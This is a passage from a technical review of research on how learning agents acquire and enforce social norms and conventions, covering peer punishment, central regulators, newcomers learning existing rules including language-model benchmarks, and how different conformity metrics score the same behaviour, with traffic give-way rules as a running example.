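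These correlations do not prove that practice at punishing helps agents avoid poison, because a population that learned everything quickly would both punish more early on and avoid poison sooner. A stronger test would keep a single taboo and add a few scripted agents that are permanently marked, which would give the learners extra practice at punishing without an extra rule. If the learners then avoided poison as well as the two-taboo groups did, practice would be the likely cause. Tanner offered a similar explanation for why parking cars learned more from a broad rule than from a narrow one, but those cars could only practise complying.

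The benefit to the group was temporary. When Köster and colleagues divided training into ten equal periods, the two-taboo populations earned clearly more in the third and fourth but had lost that advantage by the end. By then agents had little left to learn from the second taboo, and it still lowered the group's score, because agents had to leave harmless berries alone and every punishment lost the group 20 points.

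The benefit also tended to be larger with more agents, more types of berry or a longer delay before the poison took effect, but not consistently. Among groups of six to ten agents, for example, it was greatest with eight. The researchers measured the benefit in the part of training where the standard version, which has eight agents, had already shown an effect. If larger or smaller groups benefit earlier or later, this choice would make eight look better than it is.

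Köster and colleagues published the work in 2022 as *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. Its result applies to learners that are still bad at enforcement, in a world where they use the same skill to enforce every rule, so it does not mean that pointless road rules would make drivers safer. A useless give-way rule would also hold up traffic, whereas an agent that skips one harmless berry still has 22 other safe types to eat.

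The experiment also does not explain how a group comes to have a taboo. The designer chose which berries were forbidden, marked the offenders and awarded 35 points for each correct punishment. Köster and colleagues say they have not shown norms emerging, and compare the arrangement to medieval Iceland, where a "lawspeaker" declared the rules and private individuals enforced them. The agents learned for themselves how to enforce the taboo, and that doing so earned them points.

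### Who pays the punisher?

Without the reward for punishing, an agent that punished in the berry world would lose 20 points and gain nothing. Every agent might want the poison taboo enforced, but each would do better to leave the punishing to others. This is the second-order free-rider problem. If agents keep a rule but don't enforce it, the first-order problem returns, in which some agents break the rule while others keep it.

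Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025), in *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, varied the reward for punishing. They criticise the berry experiment for containing no real conflict between individual and group, since a poisoned agent harms only itself. Their own agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gets a higher reward by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if both cooperate than if both defect. After each round, agents decide whether to punish somebody. The punisher loses 10 units of reward and the target loses 3. An agent that punishes a defector also receives 7 units in one set of simulations and 12 in the other.

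With the smaller refund, the punisher lost 3 overall for each correct punishment. Agents stopped punishing, and every population ended in defection. With the larger refund, punishers gained 2 each time, and every population learned to cooperate.

Dasgupta and Musolesi had also tried a way for punishers to recover their losses later. Punishing a defector improved an agent's public reputation, and in some simulations agents chose their partners by reputation, so punishing could bring an agent more games. This was not enough to make up for the punisher's loss of 3. They did not test smaller losses, so reputation might still support punishment that costs the punisher very little, such as honking.

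They also compared punishment by the partner who had just played (direct punishment) with punishment by an uninvolved agent (third-party punishment). All the results in the table come from simulations with the larger refund.

| Who could punish | Cooperation at the end | Total reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The partner | Lowest | Highest |
| An uninvolved agent | Higher | Lower |
| Both | Highest, and reached soonest | Lowest |

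The two rankings are exact opposites, mostly because of mistaken punishments. Punishing a defector lowers the group's total by 1 point (the punisher gains 2 and the target loses 3), but punishing a cooperator lowers it by 13. In populations with direct punishment, cooperation took about 350 episodes to emerge, so the agents had plenty of defectors to learn from and eventually punished nobody else. Where uninvolved agents could punish, cooperation spread so early that many agents had apparently seen too few defectors to learn whom to punish, and they kept punishing cooperators. Agents allowed both forms of punishment had twice as many opportunities to make this mistake.

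Someone who measured only cooperation would therefore choose the arrangement that left the agents poorest. The same could happen with give-way rules. If cars honked at or blocked every driver that seemed to hesitate over a rule, traffic might be very slow even though conformity was very high.

Another proposed remedy for the second-order problem is a metanorm, a rule that requires agents to punish those that fail to punish. This moves the problem up a level, because some agent must then punish those that ignore the metanorm. Dasgupta and Musolesi describe a way to limit this regress, in which all agents pay into a common fund for fines before the game begins. Even before anyone breaks a rule, the fund reveals which agents will not contribute. It is also a step towards handing enforcement to a central authority.

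### Letting the group decide what is wrong

A designer defines the offence in both of these experiments. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky and colleagues let the agents define it, who had no list of forbidden acts and could only observe what others punished.

Whenever one agent is close enough to fire its beam at another, it has an opportunity to punish. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire as approval. Every agent receives a record of all these decisions, including what the deciding agent could see each time. Each agent uses this record to train a classifier, a neural network that estimates whether the group would punish what a given image shows.

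The classifier's estimate, Ψ, then changes what the agent earns for firing at somebody:

- +α if Ψ is at least 0.5, meaning that the group would probably disapprove of the target
- −β if Ψ is below 0.5

Agents receive no reward or penalty for not punishing. In the main experiments, β was twice α, so the penalty for a punishment out of line with the group was twice the reward for one in line with it. The design deals with the second-order problem by building the motive to punish into each agent, much as people may feel satisfaction at telling off a queue-jumper.

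The method can turn a slight tendency into a firm rule. The training procedure gives punished and unpunished cases equal total weight, although unpunished ones are far more common. A classifier trained this way will predict disapproval for anything that agents punish more often than average, even if they rarely punish it. Suppose agents take 2% of their opportunities to fire overall, but 3% when the target is grey and 1% when it is red. The classifier will then predict disapproval of grey agents. Agents will earn a bonus for firing at grey targets and lose reward for firing at red ones, so the gap will widen. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a "bandwagon" effect.

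The tests used two games. In the first, 16 agents eat red, green and blue berries and can replant the bushes in a different colour. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so everyone gains if the group agrees on one. Half the agents get double reward from red berries and the other half from green, so none prefers blue. In the second game, agents eat apples, which grow only if the group cleans up one of two kinds of pollution more than the other. In both games, agents would rather eat than replant or clean. An agent's colour shows what it did last, with grey for eating.

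One hit freezes an agent for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterwards takes 10 points from it and removes it from the game for another 25 steps. Agents therefore also have selfish reasons to fire, such as keeping a rival away from a berry.

The researchers compared their agents with ones that used the same learning algorithm but got no bonus for punishing with the group. They ran the berry game 20 times and the cleaning game 10 times. In the berry game, agents with the classifier pushed the most common colour above half of the field on average and earned more in total, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. They also did better in the cleaning game. They hit others about as often as the comparison agents did in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so the gain must have come from whom they hit.

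Separate groups settled on different colours, including blue. If agents happen to plant blue early on and punish those who plant nothing, the classifier learns to approve of planting blue, and the group keeps doing it. In a rough calculation that ignores the work of planting, if an all-blue field yields a reward of 1, an all-red or all-green field would yield 1.5, because half the agents would get double. A field split equally between the colours would yield only about 0.44, because every colour would grow slowly. A blue norm is therefore much better than no agreement but worse than a red or green norm. A measure that counted only how many agents planted their group's colour would rate all three norms equally.

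Vinitsky and colleagues accept that other games might lead their agents to harmful or deeply unfair norms, though they do not demonstrate any. They see this possibility as realistic because human groups also enforce bad norms.

Further runs of the cleaning game tested changes to the design. When each agent could learn only from punishments it had witnessed, the group earned less than with public records but still more than the comparison agents. Making α and β equal also reduced the benefit slightly. The largest effect came from changing how long the classifier learned. In the main experiments, the researchers had frozen it early in training. When they let it keep learning throughout, the group's reward rose sharply at first and then collapsed.

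One possible but unconfirmed reason is that successful enforcement removes the classifier's training examples. Once agents stop free-riding, there are no free-riders to punish, and the classifier may forget that the group disapproved of them. Conformity depends on that knowledge, so it could then weaken. Freezing the classifier prevents this, but would make it hard for the group to adapt to a new rule.

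The approach should suit traffic, and the researchers suggest that cars could share records of honking through a common database. But their classifier works from a single image, so it needs a visible sign of what an agent has done, which the colours supply. Give-way rules often depend on the order of events, and a photograph of a car in the middle of a junction does not show whether it arrived first or pushed in. The researchers propose using short video clips instead, which would be essential for a rule such as first come, first served.

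### A regulator instead of neighbours

Peer punishment works only if agents are allowed to harm one another, which may be unacceptable among cars. Cheang, José and Sichman, in *Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency*, give this as a reason for using a central regulator. Theirs is itself a learning agent. Five players take turns drawing up to 1,500 units each from a shared stock, which regrows after every round by

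0.3R(1 − R/50,000),

where R is the amount left. Regrowth is fastest at R = 25,000, when it adds 3,750 units. This allows each player 750 per turn, half of what it could take. If everyone takes the maximum, the stock soon runs out.

The regulator sets a consumption limit and a multiplier that determines the fine for exceeding it, both of which the players can see. The environment collects the fines automatically, and the regulator earns more when the players consume more in total over each period. The second-order problem disappears because no player has to spend anything on punishing another, but the group now needs a regulator that can detect every breach and has the right objective.

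In the first of two experiments, the regulator could revise its rules every 50, 100, 200 or 500 steps. More frequent revision generally worked better. With revision every 50 steps, players reached about 600,000 units per episode, roughly 80% of what the stock could yield at its most productive level. That figure later fell by a third, which Cheang and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

Part of the advantage may have come from practice. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a regulator that acts every 50 steps makes up to 20 decisions, while one that acts every 500 makes up to two. The second therefore has less control over the stock and also far less experience to learn from. Training the second for ten times as many episodes would give both about the same number of decisions to learn from and show how much of the difference remains.

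In the second experiment, the researchers fixed the fine multiplier at 0.5, 1, 2 or 3 and let the regulator set only the limit. Groups with multipliers of 2 and 3 tended to settle at higher consumption than those with 0.5 and 1. Cheang and colleagues suggest that larger fines give players a stronger signal to learn from. A simpler explanation may be that the larger fines make breaches unprofitable, just as a fine in the crossing game has to exceed 2. If the fine is the multiplier times the excess, as the name suggests, a player that takes 100 units too many pays 50 at a multiplier of 0.5 and still comes out ahead. It breaks even at 1 and loses only above 1. Comparing multipliers of 0.9 and 1.1 would help to separate the two explanations, since the signals are almost equally strong but only the fine at 1.1 removes the profit.

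Letting the regulator also choose the multiplier brought no noticeable gain, but with ten runs per setting and large swings during training, small differences would have been hard to detect.

### Rules that need no punisher

Some rules avoid the second-order problem because agents gain nothing by breaking them. Puelma Touzel analyses such norms, which this report calls conventions, as correlated equilibria that involve no punishment by peers or a regulator. In this account, an agent knows from the norm both what to do and what to expect of others.

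The example is the game of Chicken at an intersection. A driver gets 3 if both stop, 1 if it stops while the other goes, 3 + L if it goes while the other stops, and 0 if both go. L measures the temptation to go when the other driver stops. Each driver sees only its own signal, which is either "stop" or "go". In the simplest case, the two signals are never both "go", and they are both "stop" with probability b.

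A driver told to stop doesn't know whether the other has the same signal. The chance that it does is 2b/(1 + b), and obeying is the better choice only if

b < 1/(1 + 2L).

With L = 0.5, the drivers keep obeying the signals even if both are told to stop up to half the time. With L close to 2, the limit is about 20%. Drivers who follow the signals can still earn up to about 1.8 times the average reward of drivers at the mixed equilibrium.

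Puelma Touzel also modelled a population in which more successful norms spread. When b was high, following the signals took over from most starting points. When b was low, doing the opposite of the signals also became stable. This makes sense because the two drivers then usually get different signals, so swapping the meanings of "stop" and "go" still sends exactly one of them across.

The model also shows how much a punisher could add. With L = 1, drivers obey only if b is below a third, which limits their average reward to about 2.67. If anyone who went on a "stop" signal were fined 1, drivers would do better to obey for any b below 1, and the average could approach 3. Enforcement would be worthwhile only if it used up less than about 0.33 of reward per driver at each meeting.

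In the crossing game, the best signals always send exactly one car across, so drivers already have reason to obey and a fine could not raise the average reward further. Neighbours willing to punish are more useful in a case like Tanner's car park, where a car could keep a contested space at little risk.

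## Newcomers who must learn an existing rule

A newcomer to an established group has no written code to follow, as ships do, and did not learn alongside the others from the start, as the berry eaters and their punishers did. Putting a trained agent into such a group is also a good way to test whether its behaviour depends on a shared rule. Suppose a group plays the crossing game with a crash penalty of 7 and gives priority to the right.

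| Newcomer's policy | Average payoff among copies of itself | Average payoff in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Priority to the right | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Priority to the left | 1.5 | −3.5 |
| Always yields | 0 | 0.5 |

The second newcomer has learned a good rule, but in this group half of its meetings end in a crash and in the other half both drivers wait. The third has no rule for taking turns, and its payoff doesn't fall when it changes groups. A fall in payoff after a change of group therefore suggests that an agent relied on its old partners to behave in a particular way.

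*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test games for multi-agent learning, includes a "visitor mode" in which unfamiliar agents outnumber the agents being tested. Researchers can use it to check whether the visitors pick up the group's conventions without retraining.

A fall in payoff does not show what the old convention was or when the agent used it. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, studied this problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own. They calculated how often each play would be expected to fail if players took hints literally. Human players failed 26 percentage points less often, presumably because they read more into the hints. A similar method at a junction would use positions and speeds to calculate the expected collision rate for cars that pull out, then look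 for situations in which the actual rate is much lower. Good brakes could also produce such a gap, so the gap would only show where to look for a rule.

### Two sides of the road

In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich trained groups of ten agents to drive around a grid. An agent gets 1 point for reaching its goal, then receives a new goal. It loses 5 points for hitting another agent and 0.1 for hitting a wall. It knows where its goal is but sees only the agents nearby. A large collision penalty early in training could teach agents never to move, so Lerer and Peysakhovich raised it gradually over the first half of training.

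The 20 training runs split between driving on the left and driving on the right. The researchers then placed an agent from one run among nine from another. It did well if both runs had settled on the same side and worse if they had not. The researchers call two conventions incompatible if a mixture of them is not an equilibrium, meaning that at least one agent in the mixed group would gain by changing its policy. Priority to the right and priority to the left are also incompatible.

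### A few observations of the group

A newcomer that practises only by self-play has to be lucky to learn the right side. It could instead imitate recordings of the group, but then it would have to learn everything about driving from those recordings. Lerer and Peysakhovich combined the two methods. Their newcomer practises with simulated partners and adjusts its policy π to increase

reward in self-play + λ Σ log π(a | s).

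The sum is over recorded examples, each a situation s and the action a that a group member took in it. The second term increases as the policy assigns more probability to the recorded actions, and λ sets that term's weight.

Twenty examples, two from each of the ten agents, were enough to guide newcomers to the group's side of the road. Newcomers that only imitated these examples drove badly.

So few examples were enough because the agents had already learned to drive through self-play and only had to learn which of two conventions to follow. A system of give-way rules could require more examples. In the crossroads simulations by Morales and colleagues, populations chose a rule separately for each of 12 situations. If each example showed one of these situations at random, with equal probability, a newcomer would need about 37 examples on average to see all 12.

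The method assumes that the group's behaviour is an equilibrium of the game in which the newcomer practises. Priority to the right meets this condition in the crossing game. Tanner's parking rule probably meets it only if the practice simulator includes the penalty. Otherwise, self-play would discourage the newcomer from giving way, while the recorded examples teach it to do so. The method therefore suits conventions better than norms, unless the newcomer already knows what the group punishes.

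Examples can also lead agents to a convention that self-play seldom finds. In another of Lerer and Peysakhovich's games, two agents could each collect plants for a reward of 1 or catch a stag together for 5 each. Ordinary self-play never produced stag hunters. Newcomers given a moderate number of examples from a stag hunter often learned to hunt stags.

In *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*, Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020) object that it may be hard to record everything a driver was responding to. They add a second source of data, a list of the group's actions without the situations that prompted them. A second network learns to distinguish the newcomer's actions from the group's, and the newcomer learns to make them harder to distinguish. With this addition, newcomers matched the group's convention more closely, even with as few as two examples that paired an action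 with its situation.

Such a list would help a driver learn to keep left, but it would not show which car has priority. Whether priority goes to the right or to the left, each driver goes in half of its meetings and waits in the other half, so both rules produce the same list. The newcomer needs at least one example that includes where the other car was. Tucker and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, their second network cannot distinguish policies that use each action equally often.

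### Doing without examples

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) considered agents that had never observed each other. Two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, so two agents from separate runs average only about 0.11. Other-play trains each agent with partners for whom the nine identical levers are shuffled. The agent learns to choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one both players can distinguish from the rest.

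At a junction, this method would avoid priority to the right, because priority to the left would work equally well. It might favour letting the nearer car go first, a rule that stays the same when left and right are swapped. But the method works only if the strangers have trained in the same way, so it would not help a car entering a town that already gives priority to the right.

A map can also supply part of the local rule. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, trained a policy to imitate drivers in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. Cars reached their goals there 42% of the time. After self-play on a Singapore map that included the direction of traffic, this rose to between 87% and 94%, without any recordings of Singapore drivers. In one example, cars trained in Singapore kept left in Boston, and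 two collided head-on.

Most of the improvement in Singapore came from cars staying on the road, which had little to do with other drivers. Off-road failures fell from 36.0% to 0.9%, while collision failures fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. In the main tests, one policy also drove every moving car, so the tests did not place a newcomer among local drivers. Wang and colleagues add that a map does not capture local driving culture. To learn that culture, a car needs some evidence of how people drive, such as the half-hour of recordings that Cornelisse and colleagues combined with self-play.

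### Learning a hidden rule on the spot

These newcomers prepare before they meet the group, whereas in *NormGym*, Li and colleagues test whether a newcomer can work out a rule while acting among agents that already follow it. Each community has 6 to 10 agents, including the newcomer, in a small grid world such as a café or a bank. The newcomer has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Any agent that breaks the hidden rule gets a red cross that all agents can see for one step.

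The 50 rules are arbitrary, like the taboo on harmless berries, so that a language model cannot simply recall them.

| Family | Rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave through the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue starts one step to the right of the counter and then runs straight back |
| Allocation | 11 | Only one agent at a time may be in a marked zone |

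The last example is the closest to a give-way rule, because a newcomer that reaches an occupied zone has to wait. The queueing rules fix the shape of the line, so a newcomer has to find the end of the line and move up only when the place ahead is free.

The newcomer has 200 steps in the café to learn the rule. At each step, a language model receives a picture and a written description, chooses a move and writes its best guess at the rule. One of the other agents ignores the rule so that the newcomer can observe violations. The researchers then keep the newcomer's final guess unchanged and test it in three new episodes in the café and three in a place the newcomer has not seen. They design all six episodes so that the shortest route breaks the rule.

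Joint success is the share of test episodes in which the newcomer completes both goals without a violation, so an agent cannot score by standing still. Small lapses also lower the score sharply. If the rule applies to 30 moves in an episode and an agent complies with probability 98% on each, it will complete only about 55% of episodes without a violation.

### How the newcomers did

The table gives joint success in the café by family, and overall success in both settings. DQN is a deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the figures are for the better of the two versions tested.

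| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All, café | All, unseen places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| DQN | 44.4% | 0% | 0% | 9.1% | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| Best human attempt at each rule | 100% | 100% | 88% | 67% | 88% | 88% |
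| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 100% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% | 88.7% |

Opus 5 scored highest overall of the seven language models tested. It did nearly as well in unfamiliar places, so it had usually learned more than a safe route through the café. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the rule raised its score from 44.0% to 90.7%, so most of its failures came from not knowing the rule.

The differences between models within a family are less certain than they look, because all three café tests of a rule follow a single learning phase. The large gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on queueing is therefore based on 16 attempts to learn a rule, not 48.

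For the human figure, Li and colleagues counted only the best attempt at each rule. Fifty people tried two rules each from a set of 25, so about four people tried each rule. If every attempt had a 41% chance of success, at least one of four attempts would succeed 88% of the time. The average participant may therefore have done worse than Opus 5. The researchers included people mainly to check that the tasks were solvable.

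The DQN agents did much worse, even though each trained on one rule for a million steps. Without penalties for violations and collisions, one version completed all its tasks in the café, but its joint success was only 6.7%. With the penalties, its task success fell to 10.7% and its joint success rose only to 8.0%. The penalized agent waited on 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of episodes it waited on every step.

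The size of the penalties helps explain this. An agent gains 10 for each goal, and loses 20 for each violation and 0.1 for each step. Leaving by the wrong door brings one penalty, which the two goals offset. But an agent that ignores the even-turns rule on a 20-step walk breaks it about ten times and loses 200, while one that stands still for a whole 200-step training episode loses only 20. An agent that hasn't yet discovered the rule therefore does better by standing still.

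### Learning from other agents' mistakes

Li and colleagues also tracked how the models' guesses changed during the 200 steps. Another language model scored each guess against the true rule. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly in the first 50 steps and little after that, although the models were still breaking the rule. Their guesses improved most after their own violations, less after they saw another agent sanctioned, and hardly at all after they saw others comply.

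This is a poor way to learn a rule of the road, since a driver should not need a near miss to discover who goes first. It also contrasts with the theory of Leibo and colleagues, which predicts that newcomers adopt a group's norms by observing what the group sanctions. Human participants mostly reported learning from watching others, or from both watching others and their own violations.

The prompts may have caused part of the difference. When a model broke the rule, its prompt included a written notice, and the program could keep the event in memory long after. When another agent broke the rule, a red cross appeared in the picture for one step. The memory template has no place for the cross, so it was lost unless the model mentioned it in its reasoning. Recording everyone's sanctions in the same way would show how much of the difference comes from the models themselves.

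Limited memory is a less convincing explanation in one case the researchers describe. GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that agents must not move within six cells of a member of another social group. Over the next 56 steps, it saw other agents make 173 such moves without being sanctioned, but it revised its conclusion only after it was penalized itself. That is about three counterexamples per step, so even its memory of the last ten steps would have included around 30.

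Fine-tuning a small model helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained it on 33 rules and tested it on 17 others from the same families. Training it both to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' actions raised its joint success from 0 to 13.7%, or seven of 51 episodes. Its accuracy in judging actions rose from 53% to 84%. But when it had to discover a new rule by interacting with the community, its guesses still barely changed after other agents' sanctions.

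### Rules and habits

A newcomer that copies everything the existing agents do may follow their rule without distinguishing it from their other habits. To test for this, Li and colleagues took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave the existing agents an extra habit that nobody enforced. The model still scored 100% on six of the eight. This is encouraging, but the test used only rules that were easy for the model.

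Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, found much more copying in a different setting. A newcomer joined a debate between language models, which shared their reasoning only if the newcomer followed a hidden style rule, such as including a certain symbol, and otherwise answered "No response." Remembering past debates was not enough for the newcomer to learn the rule. Adding a component designed to work out the rule helped, but newcomers then also copied individual members' harmless quirks.

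Copying every habit is reasonable when copying has no downside and missing a rule leads to exclusion. To give copying a downside, Wynn and colleagues limited answers to 200 words and gave some members long-winded habits, such as starting with a sonnet. Newcomers generally did not become more selective. When the strongest model ran the added component, accuracy and conformity to the real rule both fell by more than half.

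In *NormGym*, even correct guesses often included invented restrictions. Of all the separate rules in Opus 5's final guesses, 43% had no basis in the true rule. In one case, Opus 5 described the queue correctly but added an exit route and areas to avoid. A newcomer can obey such imaginary rules and still achieve joint success, as long as they don't stop it from finishing.

### A community that cannot change its mind

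The other agents in *NormGym* are scripted. Except for the deliberate rule-breaker in the learning phase, they know the rule from the start and plan the most efficient route that complies with it. The environment imposes the sanctions. The benchmark therefore tests whether a newcomer can learn an existing rule, not how a group might develop one. Lerer and Peysakhovich's newcomers also joined nine agents that had finished learning, but those agents had developed their convention themselves.

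A fixed community makes the test fair, because every newcomer faces the same rule, but it also leaves all the adapting to the newcomer. If the other drivers were still learning, they might start braking for a newcomer that always pushed in, and its violations would do it less harm over time. The newcomer in *NormGym* also never has to sanction anyone, although Li and colleagues introduce the problem with a new care-home worker who is expected to enforce the house rules as well as follow them.

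## The same behaviour scored in different ways

Li and colleagues score whole episodes in *NormGym*, while Tanner scores single time steps. Both report percentages, but an agent could do well on one measure and badly on the other. The table compares how the main studies set up and scored their tests.

| Study | Who supplies the rule | Penalty, and who imposes it | What agents observe | Independent learning? | Unit of counting | Controls | Main result |
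|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanner | Designer | For each step of keeping a contested space; environment | Nearest car and space, sometimes two extra distances | Yes, with one shared network | Time step | No penalty; extra information | No conformity without a penalty, some with one |
| Pal and colleagues | The cars | For crashes, equal for both cars; environment | Noisy distance readings, traffic light | No: central critic, summed returns | Unclear ("of time") | None for right of way | 85% first come, first served |
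| Sisask and colleagues | Road markings | For crashes; environment | Road, stop lines, nearby traffic | Own rewards, one shared policy | Encounter | Same encounters with stop lines hidden | Side-road car yields in 41% |
| Capasso and colleagues | Designer | For crashes, larger for the car that should wait; environment | Images with priority shown by colour | Own rewards, one shared network | Episode | Cars start together at equal speed | 98.5%, 99.0% and 86.3% |
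| Mashayekhi and colleagues | The cars | For crashes and waiting; environment | Three cells at the junction | Own payoffs, with experience passed to newcomers | Whole run | Heavier traffic moved to the other road | North–south cars go first in 508 of 1,000 runs |
| Müller and colleagues | Maritime code | For breaches; environment | Own motion, the other ship, the goal | One learner | Scenario with a duty to give way | Random and searched scenarios | 78%, or 89–90% with searched training scenarios |
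| Köster and colleagues | Designer | For eating taboo berries; other agents | Surroundings, marks on offenders | Yes, with separate networks | Taboo berry eaten | No taboo; one extra taboo | Fewer breaches with two taboos than with one |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | The group | For whatever the group punishes; other agents | Surroundings, record of all sanctions | Yes, apart from that record | Share of the field in one colour | No bonus for punishing with the group | Most common colour covers over half |
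| Lerer and Peysakhovich | The group | For crashes; environment | Own goal, nearby agents | Own rewards, separate policies | Newcomer's reward | Partners from other training runs | Two incompatible conventions |
| Li and colleagues | Designer | For each breach; environment | Whole scene, all sanctions | One newcomer among scripted agents | Episode, with the task completed | Direct routes that break the rule; unseen places | 55% for the best model |

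Only Pal et al. and Sisask et al. report a conformity rate for a give-way rule that was not built into any reward or penalty. Their rates, 85% and 41%, measure conformity to different rules in different units, so they do not show that one group of cars was twice as orderly as the other.

### One record, six scores

Suppose four cars, A to D, share a car park for five episodes. When two cars want the same space, the car farther from it should give it up. Each episode contains two such encounters.

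| Episode | What the farther car does in each encounter | Do all four cars park? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A holds on for nine steps and gives way on the tenth; B gives way at once | Yes |
| 2 | B gives way at once; C holds on for all five steps | Yes |
| 3 | B gives way at once; C gives way on its second step | Yes |
| 4 | B gives way at once; D holds on for all six steps | Yes |
| 5 | B gives way at once; A gives way on its second step | No, A runs out of time |

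The record supports any conformity score from 27% to 80%.

| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Per time step | Gave way on 8 of the 30 steps on which the rule applied | 27% |
| Per encounter | Gave way in 8 of 10 encounters | 80% |
| Per agent | Average of the cars' own encounter rates: 100%, 100%, 50% and 0% | 63% |
| Per episode | No failure to give way in 3 of 5 episodes | 60% |
| Population share | 2 of 4 cars always gave way | 50% |
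| Joint success | No failure to give way, and every car parked, in 2 of 5 episodes | 40% |

Car A's behaviour in the first episode scores 1 out of 10 per step and 1 out of 1 per encounter. Leaving that encounter out would raise the per-step score from 27% to 35% but lower the per-encounter score from 80% to 78%. A per-step score combines whether cars give way with how long they take. If researchers published the per-encounter score and the typical delay separately, readers could distinguish cars that are slow to give way from cars that don't give way.

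The encounter score is higher than the average across cars because car B, which always gives way, takes part in half the encounters. It is the better guide to what a rival can expect at its next meeting. The average across cars gives more weight to C and D, which faced the rule less often. The population share uses a strict threshold that excludes C for one lapse and D on the evidence of a single encounter. Researchers who simulate simple games can avoid this problem by reading each agent's policy directly.

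Joint success is lower than the episode score because A ran out of time in an episode without any breaches. Joint success counts both breaches and unfinished tasks as failures, so it should be reported with the task result. In the café tests, Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its goals but had joint success in only 55.3% of episodes, so most of its failures must have been breaches. Li and colleagues also ran the same tests on two planning programs. The one that ignored the rule completed every task but had a joint success of 0%. The other accounted for the rule and scored 100% on both measures, so obeying the rule never made a task impossible.

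Ranking the ships by joint success instead of compliance would also put ordinary training ahead of search training. On random scenarios, ships with ordinary training reached their goal 75.1% of the time and complied 95.7% of the time, counting scenarios without any duty to give way. They must have done both in at least 70.8% of scenarios. The search-trained ships complied slightly more often, as Müller and colleagues intended, but they reached their goal at most 46.7% of the time, so their joint success cannot have been higher than that.

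None of the six methods distinguishes between barely obeying a rule and obeying it comfortably. Müller and colleagues therefore calculated a margin, which is positive if the ship obeys the rule and negative if it breaks it. They divided distances by the ship's maximum speed, and differences in angle or speed by the fastest rate at which the ship could change them, so the margin is roughly the number of seconds between the ship and a breach. On random scenarios with a duty to give way, the average margin was about 11 after ordinary training and 15 to 17 after search-based training. The margin can show when a policy usually obeys the rule but leaves little room for error.

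A score can also cover only the parts of a rule that researchers can define. The maritime code requires a ship in an emergency to minimise the risk of collision but does not specify how. Krasowski and Althoff programmed three emergency manoeuvres. The ship turns 90° if the other vessel is almost straight ahead, accelerates if that would be enough to escape a vessel coming up from behind, and otherwise steers behind the other vessel. They acknowledge that they cannot verify whether these manoeuvres minimise risk, so their count of zero breaches does not test this part of the duty.

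### Large groups and clean episodes

An episode score also depends on how many cars take part. A group of n cars contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If each pair obeys the rule with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of an episode without an infraction is

p^(n(n − 1)/2).

If each pair of cars follows the give-way rule with probability 0.97, independently of the other pairs, a four-car episode has six pairs and no violations 83% of the time. An eight-car episode has 28 pairs and no violations only 43% of the time, although each pair is just as likely to comply.

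The same formula can be applied in reverse to the priority-to-the-right results. Capasso and colleagues started at most one car from each lane, so the calculation assumes that every lane had one. It also assumes that every pair of cars came into conflict.

| Intersection | Cars | Pairs | Episodes without infraction | Implied obedience per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.5% |
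| Medium | 4 | 6 | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| Hard | 8 | 28 | 86.3% | 99.5% |

On these assumptions, pairs of cars at the hard intersection were about as obedient as pairs at the easy one. With 28 pairs behaving at the easy intersection's rate, 86.8% of episodes would be clean, almost exactly the observed figure. At the medium intersection's rate, 95.4% would be clean. The number of cars may therefore explain nearly all of the lower score or only about a third of it, depending on which smaller intersection is the fairer comparison.

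The assumption that every pair conflicts is certainly too strong. At the hard intersection, the two lanes of each road carry cars in the same direction, and many other paths never cross. If the same share of pairs conflicts everywhere, all three rates fall, but those for the easy and hard intersections remain about equal. If all the pairs conflict at the easy intersection but only seven of the 28 do at the hard one, obedience per conflict at the hard one is 97.9%. The infraction rate per conflict would then be about four times that at the easy intersection, which would support Capasso and colleagues' explanation that larger spaces lead cars to take more risks.

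The assumption that infractions are independent is also doubtful. A car that jumps ahead of three others breaks the rule in three pairs, but only one episode counts as a failure. When infractions cluster like this, the formula overestimates how often pairs followed the rule. Counting the conflicting pairs and the infractions among them would avoid the need for either assumption.

### Why parking cars held on and crossing cars waited

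Without a penalty for breaking the rule, Tanner's cars never gave way by that study's measure. At the Tartu stop lines, one car gave way in every encounter, also without a penalty. Pal and colleagues report that their cars mostly left the junction in the order they arrived. Each study defined giving way differently, so these results conflict less than they seem to.

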